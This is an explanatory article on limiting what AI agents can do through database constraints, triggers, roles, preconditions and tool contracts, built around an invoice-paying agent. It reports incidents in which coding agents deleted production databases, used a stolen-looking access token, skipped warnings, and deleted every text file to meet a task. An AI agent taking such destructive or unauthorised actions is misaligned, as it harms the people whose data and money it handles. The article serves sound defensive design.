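# Domain invariants, preconditions and refinement types as limits on what AI agents do

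## What a permission leaves open, and what a constraint adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. Organisations usually control agents with permissions. A *permission* is a rule about which kinds of action an agent may take. For example, one agent may read invoices, while another may also pay them. The rule is the same for any amount, recipient or account balance, but much of the harm an agent can do with money and records depends on these details. A *constraint* is a condition on the details of an action, or on the records that the action changes. Software checks the condition and refuses any action that would break it.

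### A firm whose agent pays invoices

Suppose a firm's agent pays supplier invoices from an account holding 120,000. The firm has approved 40 suppliers and limits payments to each to 5,000 a day. It keeps a double-entry ledger, which records every payment as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, and any difference means an entry is missing or wrong.

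An invoice for 1,200 arrives from one of the 40 suppliers. The agent can correctly pay that supplier 1,200. It can also pay the 1,200 to somebody else, perhaps because it misread an account number or because a forged email claimed that the supplier had changed banks. Or it can mistakenly add a zero and pay 12,000. The permission "may make payments" covers all three, and withdrawing it would stop the correct payment as well as the two wrong ones. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that this problem is general, because refusal is all or nothing, while a useful agent needs a limit on the scope of its actions.

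The firm wants four conditions to hold whatever the agent does:

- The ledger balances.
- The schema stays intact. (The schema is the database's definition of its own tables and columns, so no action may drop a table or alter a column.)
- The cap holds: no supplier receives more than 5,000 in a day.
- Every recipient is on the list of approved suppliers.

Designers of payment systems for agents have arrived at similar rules. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, includes a policy engine that compares the recipient's address with a list and rejects a payment if it would take spending over any limit.

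Checking that a payment request is well formed is not enough. *AIRGuard* (2026) points out that an email address can be valid, and can appear in a document that the agent was asked to read, but still belong to an unauthorised recipient. Similarly, a check that the amount is a number will accept 12,000 as well as 1,200. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler checks the code that a model writes before any of it runs, but ordinary types only establish that an action has the right form, not that the agent is authorised to take it.

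### States, actions and four kinds of condition

The *state* is the set of recorded facts that a check can read. The firm's state consists of the account balance, the ledger, the day's payments to each supplier, the list of approved suppliers and the schema. The delivery of invoiced goods to the warehouse is part of the state only if somebody recorded it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) defines a state as a possible observation, which may fit several worlds.

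An *action* is one tool call or database write that the agent proposes, together with its arguments. Paying 1,200 to supplier 17 is an action.

A *precondition* is a condition on the state and the arguments that must hold before an action runs. In an example from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), an airline's software verifies that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. The firm's list and cap are both preconditions on payments. To enforce the cap, the software has to check the state as well as the arguments. A payment of 1,200 is fine in the morning, but if the same supplier has received 4,000 by the afternoon, the same payment would bring the day's total to 5,200, which is over the cap, and the software must refuse it.

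A *postcondition* must hold once the action has finished. After the payment of 1,200, the bank balance should be 1,200 lower and the firm should owe the supplier 1,200 less. Preconditions and postconditions come from the theory of program correctness, where they describe what a piece of code needs and what it delivers. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to programs that hand part of their logic to a language model. It notes that conventional code fixes the behaviour itself, whereas with a model a postcondition holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

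An *invariant* is a condition on the state that every action must preserve, whichever tool performs it. The standard example is a balanced ledger. Minsky's *Establishing Accounting Principles as Invariants of Financial Systems* proposes that a financial system should keep to double-entry bookkeeping throughout its life, even if programmers make mistaken or malicious changes to the software. Invariants are attractive for agents for a similar reason. If the firm adds a tool for correcting ledger entries next year, the invariant will already apply to it.

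Some harmful actions violate no invariant. Suppose an agent deletes the debit and credit entries for last week's payment from the ledger. Total debits and credits fall by the same amount, so the ledger still balances even though the record of the payment is gone. Detecting the loss requires comparing the ledger before and after the deletion. A *transition constraint* is a condition that relates the state before an action to the state after it, such as "entries are never deleted". *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a lecture on a 1987 theory of commercial security, gives a banking example of such a constraint, in which the morning's funds plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal the funds on hand in the evening.

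### The rule for admitting an action

These definitions combine into one rule. Let s be the current state, a the proposed action and s′ the state that a would produce. Then:

admit a in state s if and only if Pre(s, a) and I(s′)

Here Pre is the precondition and I is the invariant. For a payment of amount x to recipient r, the firm's four constraints fill in the rule as follows:

Pre(s, pay(r, x)): r is on the list in s, and (paid to r today in s) + x ≤ 5,000

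I(s′): total debits in s′ = total credits in s′, and the schema in s′ is the one that the firm fixed

Developers can write these conditions as constraints declared in the database, as contracts on the agent's tools or as refinement types, which are ordinary types with a logical condition attached. The firm could state the cap as a database invariant ("no supplier's total for today exceeds 5,000") instead of a precondition on the payment tool, and the result would be the same for a single call to that tool. But the invariant would also apply to an agent that bypasses the tool and writes a payment straight into the database.

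A transition constraint adds a third condition, T(s, s′), to the rule. The designer can instead put the relevant history into the state, as Ciliberto and colleagues do for limits that depend on the past.

The invariant I usually has several parts, and how they combine affects what a new rule can do. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a state satisfies its invariants only if every one passes, and the software runs all of them on every candidate. Adding an invariant there can only shrink the set of admitted actions. *AESP* combines whole policies in the opposite way, allowing a payment if any active policy permits it. A firm that adds a strict policy beside a lax one therefore gains no protection.

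The rule also assumes that the software can work out s′ in advance. A database can do this exactly for its own tables. A call to a bank or a hotel is less predictable, because it may fail halfway or add a fee. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore give each tool a model, D(a, s, s′), which covers every state that might occur during the call, including the intermediate ones. Their version of the rule has two parts:

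(there is some s′ with D(a, s, s′)) and (for every s′ with D(a, s, s′), C(s′) holds)

C is the constraint that the parties agreed on. The first part of the condition requires the model to cover at least one outcome of the call, and the second requires C to hold whatever the tool might do. Without the first part, the software would admit calls that the model doesn't cover, because "every outcome is acceptable" is trivially true when the model has no outcomes for a call. Designers can also use the first part to impose preconditions, by leaving forbidden calls out of the model.

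The running example is a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros, including fees. Once the agent has committed 900 euros, a new booking passes only if its maximum possible cost is 1,100 euros or less. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If a hotel can charge a fee that the model omits, the agent can exceed its budget even though the proof succeeds.

A refused action must also leave the state unchanged. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the balance is 100 and a model writes two lines of code. The first subtracts 50, and the second returns text where a number is required. The compiler rejects both lines together, so the subtraction never runs and the balance stays at 100. A system that detected the error only when it reached the second line would already have changed the balance.

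### Missed harms and false blocks

The firm cares about harm, and the constraints are an imperfect proxy for it. The table lists six payments the agent might propose, each on a day when the recipient has received nothing yet.

| Proposed payment | Covered by the permission? | Satisfies the four constraints? | Harmful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to the supplier that sent an invoice for 1,200 | Yes | Yes | No | Correct payment |
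| 1,200 to an account outside the list | Yes | No | Yes | Harm prevented |
| 12,000 on an invoice for 1,200 | Yes | No | Yes | Harm prevented |
| 1,200 to a different approved supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed harm |
| 4,000 on an invoice for 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed harm |
| 7,500 on a genuine invoice for 7,500 | Yes | No | No | False block |

A *missed harm* is a harmful action that the software allows because it satisfies every constraint. A *false block* is a legitimate action that a constraint refuses. The constraints stop one wrong recipient but not another, and one tenfold error but not a smaller one. *Consequence-level protection* means that few of the allowed actions have harmful outcomes. The number of refusals is a poor measure of this protection, because a gate can refuse many actions and still allow the serious mistakes.

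*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also records overstepping a permission separately from causing harm, because an agent can exceed its authorisation without causing material damage. The two missed harms in the table are the opposite case, in which an agent does real damage while staying within its permission.

A tighter constraint usually misses fewer harms but refuses more correct actions. With a cap of 1,000, the software would catch both missed harms in the table, but it would also refuse the correct payment of 1,200. It is often better to give the check more information. If the firm records its open invoices in the state and requires every payment to match one of them in recipient and amount, the software refuses both bad payments and allows the correct one. *ToolFence* (2026) takes this approach, with a monitor that ties a call to a stated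 recipient, a stated amount and a single use. *Agenra* (2026) similarly has developers declare which actions may affect which resources, with which arguments and how many times. Both works use the term authorisation, but rules this specific are constraints rather than permissions in the sense above.

A rule that payments must match invoices can still allow payment of a forged invoice. If a forgery produces the same records as a genuine invoice, the state s and the action a are identical in the two cases, so any check that depends only on s and a must return the same result for both.

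False blocks do harm, though sometimes only a little, since the firm can pay the 7,500 over two days. Some evidence also suggests that agents cope well with refusals. Hong and colleagues ran an airline agent on 50 customer-service tasks, with and without checks on its tools. With the checks, first-try success rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, although neither change was statistically significant. They suggest that the error message after a refusal helps the agent find an acceptable route. But false blocks were easy to avoid in this test, because the checks enforced the same policy that defined a correct answer. A cap of 5,000 is only a rough proxy for "do not overpay", so it will cause more false blocks.

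### Why a prompt is not enough, and where the check must sit

The firm could write its four conditions into the prompt, the instructions the model reads before it starts work. Models follow such instructions much of the time. To measure how often they don't, Hong and colleagues left the rules in the prompt and had the checks record violations without blocking them. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. Across their three benchmarks, the figure ranged from 20% to 78% and was highest when simulated users tried to manipulate a medical-records agent. One of the airline rules forbids cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken, but the cancellation tool did not test for this, so an agent that didn't follow the rule could still cancel the flight.

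Newer models probably break fewer rules, but a lower error rate does not make any particular payment impossible. A firm that could lose 120,000 in one afternoon may still want to rule out certain payments entirely.

Weng and colleagues rank constraints by what can break them. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model makes a mistake or an attacker's text overrides the instruction. A constraint that code checks fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest kind removes the capability, for example by not giving the agent a tool for deleting ledger entries. In 40 popular open-source agent systems, Weng and colleagues found that 67% of the constraints developers place on the request to the model are prompt-only.

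Moving a condition into code helps only if the agent cannot bypass the code. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents by requiring every route with side effects to reach the shared gate before execution. The gate is the *enforcement point*, where software checks the constraint and can still refuse the action. If the firm's payment tool checks the cap but the agent also has the password to the bank's website, the agent can get around the cap there. The check must also run before the money leaves, because afterwards it can only raise an alarm. Ciliberto and colleagues meet both requirements by running the agent in a sealed environment whose only exits are the checked tools, which is why their guarantee can cover even a hostile agent.

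The agent must also be unable to change the facts that the gate reads. If it can add a row to the table of approved suppliers, it can add any account and then pay it, and the payment will pass the check because the account is on the list.

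## Constraints declared in the database

A relational database stores data in tables of rows and columns. Developers can declare conditions when they define the tables, and the database then refuses any write that violates them, whether it comes from an application, an employee or an agent that composes its own SQL, the language used to read and change such databases. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) recalls that Ted Codd, who devised the relational model, held that these conditions belong in the database and not in the programs around it. Over the years, developers nevertheless moved most of the complicated conditions into application code. An agent that sends SQL straight to the database never runs that code, so it bypasses those conditions.

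### The types of constraint

| Type | What the database looks at | A rule it gives the firm |
|---|---|---|
| NOT NULL | One value | Every payment has a recipient |
| CHECK | The values in one row | No single payment exceeds 5,000 |
| UNIQUE, PRIMARY KEY | A row and the other rows of its table | No invoice gets paid twice |
| FOREIGN KEY | A row and its counterpart in another table | Every recipient is on the approved list |
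| EXCLUDE (PostgreSQL) | Pairs of rows in one table | No supplier has two bank accounts valid on the same date |
| Trigger | Whatever its code reads | The ledger balances |
| Assertion | Any tables in the database | Every approved supplier has a contract on file |

The firm's list of approved recipients becomes a foreign key, which is a rule that a value in one table must also appear in another:

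```sql
CREATE TABLE approved_recipient (
  account     text PRIMARY KEY
);

CREATE TABLE payment (
  payment_id  integer PRIMARY KEY,
  invoice_id  integer NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  recipient   text    NOT NULL REFERENCES approved_recipient,
  amount      numeric NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0 AND amount <= 5000),
  paid_on     date    NOT NULL
);
```

The keyword REFERENCES creates the foreign key. If an agent inserts a payment to an account outside the list, the database returns an error and stores nothing. CHECK rejects a payment of 12,000 in the same way, and UNIQUE rejects a second payment for the same invoice. UNIQUE also means the firm can no longer settle an invoice for 7,500 in two payments on two days, as it previously could.

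The foreign key also differs slightly from the rule the firm wants, which is a precondition that the recipient be on the list at the time of payment. A foreign key is an invariant, so every payment in the table, including those from past years, must have a recipient on the list. The database therefore prevents the firm from deleting any supplier it has ever paid. To stop paying a supplier, the firm has to keep the supplier's row, mark it as inactive and add a trigger that checks the mark on each new payment.

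SQL represents a missing value as NULL, and comparing NULL with a number gives "unknown" instead of true or false. Oracle's *Data Integrity* explains that a CHECK passes if its condition is true or unknown. A payment with no amount would therefore satisfy the limit of 5,000, and a payment with no recipient would satisfy the foreign key, unless those columns are also declared NOT NULL. Some databases have also accepted constraints without enforcing them. According to Modern SQL's *CHECK constraints* (2018), MySQL did this with CHECK up to version 8.0.11. A firm should therefore test that its database rejects forbidden writes.

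All of these rules govern rows in a table, but the money moves through a bank. The rules protect the money only if the software that sends transfers reads its instructions solely from stored payment rows.

### A ledger check at commit

The ledger condition involves many rows, and it is false for a moment during every correct payment. An agent may record the debit with one statement and the credit with the next, and between the two the ledger doesn't balance. Databases handle this with transactions. A *transaction* is a group of statements that take effect together, at the *commit*, or not at all, and the database can defer a check until the commit. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the firm could write:

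```sql
CREATE TABLE ledger_entry (
  entry_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
  payment_id  integer NOT NULL REFERENCES payment,
  account     text    NOT NULL,
  amount      numeric NOT NULL   -- debits positive, credits negative
);

CREATE FUNCTION check_ledger() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF (SELECT sum(amount) FROM ledger_entry) <> 0 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'ledger does not balance';
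  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END; $$;

CREATE CONSTRAINT TRIGGER ledger_balances
  AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON ledger_entry
  DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_ledger();
```

A trigger is code that the database runs whenever a certain kind of write occurs. This one adds up all the entries and, if the total isn't zero, raises an error that cancels the whole transaction. The words INITIALLY DEFERRED postpone the check until the transaction commits. Oracle's manual page *CREATE ASSERTION* gives a similar case. If every department must have an employee and every employee must belong to an existing department, nobody can add a department unless one of the two checks waits until the commit.

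The trigger above is slow because it runs once for every changed row and adds up the entire ledger each time. A practical version would add up only the entries for the payment that changed. The firm could also make the check unnecessary by having each row hold one amount, one account to debit and one account to credit. Every row would then balance, and so would the ledger. But an invoice covering goods, freight and tax would need several rows.

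### Why CHECK stops at one row

The SQL standard lets a CHECK read other rows and other tables, but most databases restrict it to the row being written, because they evaluate a CHECK only when somebody writes the row it applies to. Suppose a CHECK on each payment required the supplier to have a contract on file. If an employee deletes the contract after a payment has passed, no payment row changes, so the CHECK doesn't run and the condition is now false. The PostgreSQL documentation gives this as the reason for not supporting such checks. It adds that they can make a backup impossible to restore, because the database may load the rows in an order that breaks the condition.

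This restriction excludes totals, counts and most comparisons between rows. The firm's cap is a total, but the CHECK in the example limits only a single payment to 5,000, so an agent can still pay one supplier 3,000 in the morning and another 3,000 in the afternoon. Kalumin and Deshpande give other examples from a database of students and instructors: no instructor may have more than five advisees, an email address must be unique across three tables, and everyone with the same role must have the same access profile.

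Databases enforce uniqueness and foreign keys, even though both involve many rows. They check each one by looking up a value in an index, which lets them find the value without reading the whole table. PostgreSQL's exclusion constraints extend this method to conditions such as overlapping dates, but only within one table.

The firm can enforce its cap with a CHECK if it stores the total. It keeps a table with one row for each supplier and day, and a trigger adds each payment to the right row. CHECK (total <= 5000) on that table then rejects any payment that would push the total over the cap. Kalumin and Deshpande call such helper tables *shadow tables*. They are reliable only if every insertion, correction and deletion of a payment also updates the total in the same transaction.

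### Assertions

An *assertion* is a condition on the whole database, and the database must recheck it whenever a change to any table could break it. Assertions have been in the SQL standard since 1992, but almost no database supports them. Koppelaars (2025), in *Making SQL Assertions Work*, attributes this to the difficulty of building an efficient implementation. Re-evaluating every assertion over all the data after every write would be simple but too slow, so a usable implementation has to recognise which writes could break an assertion and, where possible, check only the affected rows. It also has to prevent transactions that run at the same time from jointly breaking an assertion.

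*CREATE ASSERTION* (Magueta, February 2026) proposed the feature to PostgreSQL's developers. Tom Lane replied that everyone who had looked at it "has run away screaming". He cited performance, complexity and the risk of deadlock, where transactions wait for each other forever. He also objected that, as he reads the standard, anyone allowed to read a table could block all updates to it by creating an assertion that no update satisfies.

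Another participant, Joe Wildish, described how a database can reduce the work of checking assertions. If an assertion requires every payment to have an approved recipient, adding a payment or removing a recipient from the approved list can violate it, but deleting a payment or adding a recipient can't. The database can derive this from the assertion's logical form, and after a new payment it needs to look up only that payment's recipient.

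Oracle introduced assertions in release 23.26.1 of its database, and Kalumin and Deshpande know of no other major system that has them. Oracle doesn't allow sums, counts or grouping inside an assertion, so the firm could not directly write two of its four conditions, "total debits equal total credits" and "no supplier receives more than 5,000 in a day". For now the firm can declare its approved list and a limit on single payments, but it needs triggers for the ledger and the daily cap. Triggers are ordinary code, and if a developer forgets to cover one kind of write, those writes go unchecked.

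### What models write when the database has no constraint

If the database doesn't enforce a condition, the agent's own SQL has to. Kalumin and Deshpande tested how often it does, in a paper for the 2027 Conference on Innovative Data Systems Research. Their test database held people (including students and instructors) and content (texts, videos and posts), and its schema left six conditions undeclared:

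- Identifiers, and also names, must be unique across the three content tables (two conditions).
- Identifiers, and also email addresses, must be unique across the three tables of people (two conditions).
- An instructor may have at most five advisees.
- People with the same role must have the same access profile.

For each of six conditions, Kalumin and Deshpande described one insertion or update. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote SQL for it five times, for a total of 60 trials. The researchers ran all 60 twice, once without mentioning the conditions and once with all of them in the prompt.

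| What the SQL contained | Conditions unstated | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 4 |
| A check that silently writes nothing on a violation | 0 | 40 |
| A check that raises an error on a violation | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing (empty response) | 0 | 1 |

The result for unstated conditions is partly unsurprising, since no model could predict that the limit on advisees is five. But the models also omitted checks that a developer might expect without being told, such as whether an identifier was already in use.

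Stating the conditions helped a great deal, and 55 of the 60 responses then contained some check. But in 40 trials, the check was a condition attached to the write, such as "insert this row if the instructor has fewer than five advisees". If the condition is false, the database reports success and changes zero rows, so the data stay valid but the agent gets no error. An agent that tried to record a payment over the firm's cap this way could then tell the supplier that the payment had been made.

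The 15 responses that raised an error give an agent something to act on. However, a plain check before a write can fail when two writers act at once, and only one of the 60 responses used PostgreSQL's general protection against such races. Some used locks, which make other writers wait, and one locked seven of the schema's eight tables to insert a single row. Including the conditions in the prompt also made the SQL much longer. For the condition on people's identifiers, the average length rose from 16 words to 153.

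Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it and do not report running it, so their figures do not measure how often data would go wrong. They also used only one scenario for each condition. A working agent that noticed that no rows had changed might try again. The inconsistency between responses is probably more worrying for the firm. Some responses protected the limit on advisees by locking the instructor's row, which works only if every other writer takes the same lock. Another response to the same scenario was a plain UPDATE that took no lock. A single writer that skips the lock can therefore break the limit even if all the others take it, whereas a constraint in the database applies to every writer.

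### Constraint indexes

Kalumin and Deshpande argue that databases should support the missing conditions themselves, and they built a *constraint index* to do this. It is a small in-memory lookup structure that holds only what the database needs to detect a violation. To keep email addresses unique across three tables, it holds one entry per address. Before inserting a student, the software locks the student's address, checks that nobody else has it, and reserves it. If the transaction fails, the software removes the reservation. For limits such as five advisees per instructor, the index holds counters. After a restart, the software rebuilds the index from the tables.

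They implemented this as an extension to PostgreSQL and compared it with shadow tables, with 256 clients sending requests at once. The gain was largest for a double limit on how many items a person may contribute to and how many contributors an item may have. With this limit, the constraint index handled 88,100 transactions a second, 2.41 times the better baseline's 36,600 and 96% of the rate with no enforcement. In the other tests where constraint indexes did all the checking, the speedup ranged from 1.09 to 1.54 times. The limit on advisees slowed the database the most, to 79% of its unconstrained rate.

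These results weaken the objection that checking such conditions on every write takes too many resources. But the prototype has a serious flaw when agents use it, because it relies on each writer to call its functions. It doesn't intercept an ordinary INSERT or UPDATE, which is what the models wrote in all 60 trials with the conditions unstated. A firm could prevent such writes by revoking the agent's write access to the tables and giving it only functions that make the reservation and the write together. Kalumin and Deshpande also wrote the structures for each condition by hand, and they leave most conditions on totals to future work. The firm would still need its triggers for the ledger and the cap.

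### Ways around a declared constraint

If an agent deletes every row of the ledger, the trigger has no entries to add up and raises no error, so the deletion goes through. Assertions that begin with "every" have the same weakness because, as Oracle's manual states, they are true when there are no rows. An assertion that something must exist can prevent this. One of Oracle's examples requires a company to have a president, so the database would reject an attempt to delete the last one. But a rule that the ledger must not be empty would still let an agent delete everything except one balanced pair of entries.

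The firm needs a transition constraint that forbids changing or deleting ledger entries. It can write a trigger that raises an error on every UPDATE or DELETE. In PostgreSQL it needs another for TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table at once, because TRUNCATE doesn't fire row-level triggers. A simpler option is to deny the agent permission to run any of the three commands on the ledger. Accountants already leave old entries unchanged and correct a mistake by adding a reversing entry.

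The foreign key protects the firm only while the agent cannot edit the list of approved recipients. The firm can ensure this through role separation. A database *role* is an account with its own set of rights, so the agent's role can be allowed to read the list while only a role that a person controls can edit it. A transition constraint can add further protection. For example, a trigger could refuse payments to any recipient added to the list less than a day ago, which gives staff time to notice a false addition.

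An agent can also remove the constraint itself if its role owns the table. In PostgreSQL this takes one line:

```sql
ALTER TABLE payment DROP CONSTRAINT payment_amount_check;
```

The owner can also disable the firm's triggers or drop the table. This is a practical risk because applications often connect as the owner so that they can run *migrations*, the scripts that change the schema when developers release a new version. None of the ordinary constraint types can express the firm's condition that the schema stays intact, which depends on who has this power. The firm should run migrations under a separate role and give the agent a role that owns nothing. PostgreSQL also has event triggers, which run when somebody changes the schema and can refuse the change even if it comes from a table's owner. Only an administrator with full rights can create one.

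For the running example, the agent's rights fit in two lines:

```sql
GRANT SELECT         ON approved_recipient    TO agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON payment, ledger_entry TO agent;
```

With only these rights, the agent can record payments but cannot delete entries, approve recipients or alter the schema. It can still record something false. These rights are permissions, since they don't depend on amounts or recipients. The constraints depend on these permissions, because an agent that could alter the schema could remove the constraints.

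### A production database that an agent emptied

In July 2026, software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model working as a coding agent, to generate sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's test suite and then started a cleanup that executed TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE. The project's test database setting contained the live database's address, so the command emptied production tables. Lemos wrote on X, "GPT-5.6 Sol just deleted my whole production database" (quoted by nocode.tech). The details come from Lemos, but OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions, and OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records similar complaints from multiple developers.

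Almost no declared constraint would have blocked this command, because an empty table satisfies every NOT NULL, CHECK and UNIQUE constraint. PostgreSQL, which Lemos's host Neon runs, normally won't truncate a table that other tables reference through foreign keys. But CASCADE makes it empty those tables too, so any foreign keys pointing to the users table would have spread the damage. A trigger on TRUNCATE would have stopped the command, though a trigger on row deletions would not have run. A role without the right to truncate would also have stopped it. Such a role would rarely block legitimate work, since a test suite needs that right on a test database but never on a production one.

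Agents with the power to change the schema have caused similar losses. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the company's own account, traces the loss of its data to a schema reset through Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases. The coding agent was working in a leftover folder that contained the production database owner's credentials. The reset dropped the tables, which would also have removed their constraints. A role that owned nothing could not have run the reset. Prisma attributes most data loss caused by agents to a handful of such commands. Its tools displayed warnings, but the error message also named the option that skips the warning, and agents used it. In one case, an agent asked to add a single field dropped 87 tables.

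Operators can also keep agents away from production data entirely. After an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production data in July 2025, the company began automatically separating development and production databases, Fortune (2025) reported.

These measures work only on commands that reach the database. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups on the same storage. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X as lifeof_jer. The agent made a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the deletion took nine seconds. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* reported that the agent had found an access token elsewhere in the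 system and that nothing restricted what the token could do. The call deleted the storage underneath the database without sending an SQL statement that the database could reject, so only a check on the call to Railway could have stopped it.

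## Preconditions and postconditions on tools

For actions that never reach a database, such as the call that deleted PocketOS's storage, developers can attach checks to the tools that an agent uses. A tool's precondition and postcondition together form its *contract*. (A "smart contract" on a blockchain is something else, namely a program that holds and moves money.)

### Hoare triples and design by contract

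In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a method for proving facts about programs. Its basic statement is the *Hoare triple*, which people now usually write as

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {b ≥ 100} b := b − 100 {b ≥ 0} means that if a balance b is at least 100, it will not be negative after the program subtracts 100. The triple doesn't cover a starting balance of 50. The program could still run and leave a balance of −50, and the triple would remain true. Nor does it cover a command that never finishes, such as a request to a bank that never replies.

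Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used these conditions to divide responsibility between programmers, a method he called *design by contract*. The programmer who writes the calling code must make sure that the precondition holds. The programmer who writes the routine may rely on that, and must in return make sure that the postcondition holds, so that the caller can rely on it. If the precondition is false, the bug is in the calling code, and if only the postcondition is false, the bug is in the routine.

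Under this division, the supplier does not have to test the precondition again inside the routine. Meyer discouraged such duplicate tests because they make programs longer and obscure who is responsible. Programmers can turn on automatic checks to find bugs, but those checks never fail in a correct program.

### When the caller is a language model

Design by contract works because programmers can correct a faulty caller. Once they fix the code that passed 12,000 instead of 1,200, it stays fixed. A language model has no line of code to fix, and it can violate a precondition that it met before.

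This happens often, at least in programming work. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent. In 43.9% of them, the agent made at least one call whose precondition was false, for example by naming a file that did not exist. About 8% of all calls had a false precondition. Most of the runs had failed at their task, so both shares are probably lower in ordinary use. A missing file produces an error message, but a payment to the wrong account goes through without one.

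The supplier's side must therefore test the precondition on every call, either inside the tool or in a gate in front of it. A gate is useful when another company wrote the tool, as with a bank's payment service. Finding out who was at fault for a bad payment still helps the firm repair its system, but it doesn't recover the money.

The gate also needs a rule for checks that it cannot complete. Shan and colleagues' detector lets a call through if it cannot determine whether a condition holds. That suits a coding agent, because a bad call usually ends in an error and a wrong refusal wastes time. A payment gate should instead refuse the payment. If it cannot read how much a supplier has received today, it cannot establish that the payment is under the cap.

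### One payment, step by step

For the firm's payment tool, the contract could look like this:

```
pay(r, x, i)        -- pay amount x to recipient r for invoice i
  requires  x > 0
            r is on the approved list
            paid_today(r) + x <= 5000
            invoice i is open, comes from r and is for exactly x
            x + 20 <= available
  ensures   0 <= fee <= 20
            balance = old(balance) - x - fee
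            paid_today(r) = old(paid_today(r)) + x
            invoice i is settled
            no other invoice or supplier total has changed
```

The word *old* refers to a value just before the call, and *available* is the balance minus any money set aside for payments in progress. The bank charges a fee of up to 20 on each payment.

Suppose the agent proposes to pay 1,200 to supplier 17 for invoice 88. The supplier has already received 3,000 today, and the account holds 120,000.

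1. The gate tests the precondition. The supplier is on the list, the invoice matches, the day's total would be 4,200, and the account has enough money.
2. The gate sets aside 1,220, which covers the payment and the largest possible fee, and counts the 1,200 towards the day's total. Another payment that starts now will see 118,780 available.
3. The tool sends the request to the bank with a unique identifier. The bank replies that it has sent 1,200 and charged 5.
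4. The gate tests the postcondition against this reply. The recipient, the amount and the fee are all as they should be.
5. The gate updates the state. The balance becomes 118,795, the unused 15 becomes available again, and the invoice is settled. The ledger receives debits of 1,200 and 5 and a credit of 1,205.

Only the gate may write to this state, which makes it *trusted state*. If the agent could update the day's total itself, it could add a payment that never happened or leave out a real one, and the next precondition check would use the wrong total.

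The third step can also fail because the bank doesn't reply, which leaves it unclear whether the payment went out. The gate shouldn't restore the old state, because the records would be wrong if the money has left. It should keep the 1,220 aside, mark the payment as unresolved and use the identifier to ask the bank about it. If the agent retries in the meantime, the gate must refuse, or the supplier may be paid twice.

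### The weakest precondition for an unknown fee

The condition x + 20 ≤ available is calculated as a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition that guarantees a given result from a command. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in the 1970s. A gate that checks the weakest precondition refuses every call that could fail to produce the required result, and no others.

Let b be the available balance, x the payment and f the fee, and suppose no other payment is in progress. The payment changes the balance as follows:

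b := b − x − f, where f can be anything from 0 to 20

The firm wants b ≥ 0 afterwards. If it knew the fee, it could find the weakest precondition by putting the new value of b into that condition:

b − x − f ≥ 0

It doesn't know the fee, so the inequality has to hold for every possible one:

for every f from 0 to 20: b − x − f ≥ 0

The left side is smallest when f is 20. The whole condition is therefore equivalent to b − x − 20 ≥ 0, or

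b ≥ x + 20

A weaker condition would allow some payments that could overdraw the account. For example, if b = 1,215 and x = 1,200, a fee of 20 would leave the balance at −5. A stricter condition such as b ≥ x + 100 would also prevent a negative balance, but it would refuse some payments that could never overdraw the account.

The weakest precondition still blocks some payments that would have turned out to be safe. With a balance of 1,215, the gate refuses the payment of 1,200 even if the bank would have charged only 5. The firm can avoid this by asking the bank for the exact fee first. If the bank set no maximum fee, no balance would be large enough, and the gate would have to refuse every payment until the bank had quoted a fee.

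### How an agent can meet a postcondition by deleting too much

A postcondition can hold after an action that nobody wanted. The computer scientist Erik Meijer gives an example in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025). A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent's deletion tool accepts a pattern, and the pattern *.txt matches every text file. The postconditions are:

```
delete_file(pattern)                       -- the tool
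  ensures: ∀ file: file ∈ glob(pattern) ⇒ file ∉ fileSystem

delete_files()                             -- the task
  ensures: foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem
```

Here glob(pattern) is the set of file names that match the pattern. The first postcondition is that all matching files are gone, and the second is that the two named files are gone. The model calls delete_file("*.txt") because one call is simpler than two. Both files disappear, so the plan satisfies the task's postcondition, but the user also loses every other text file.

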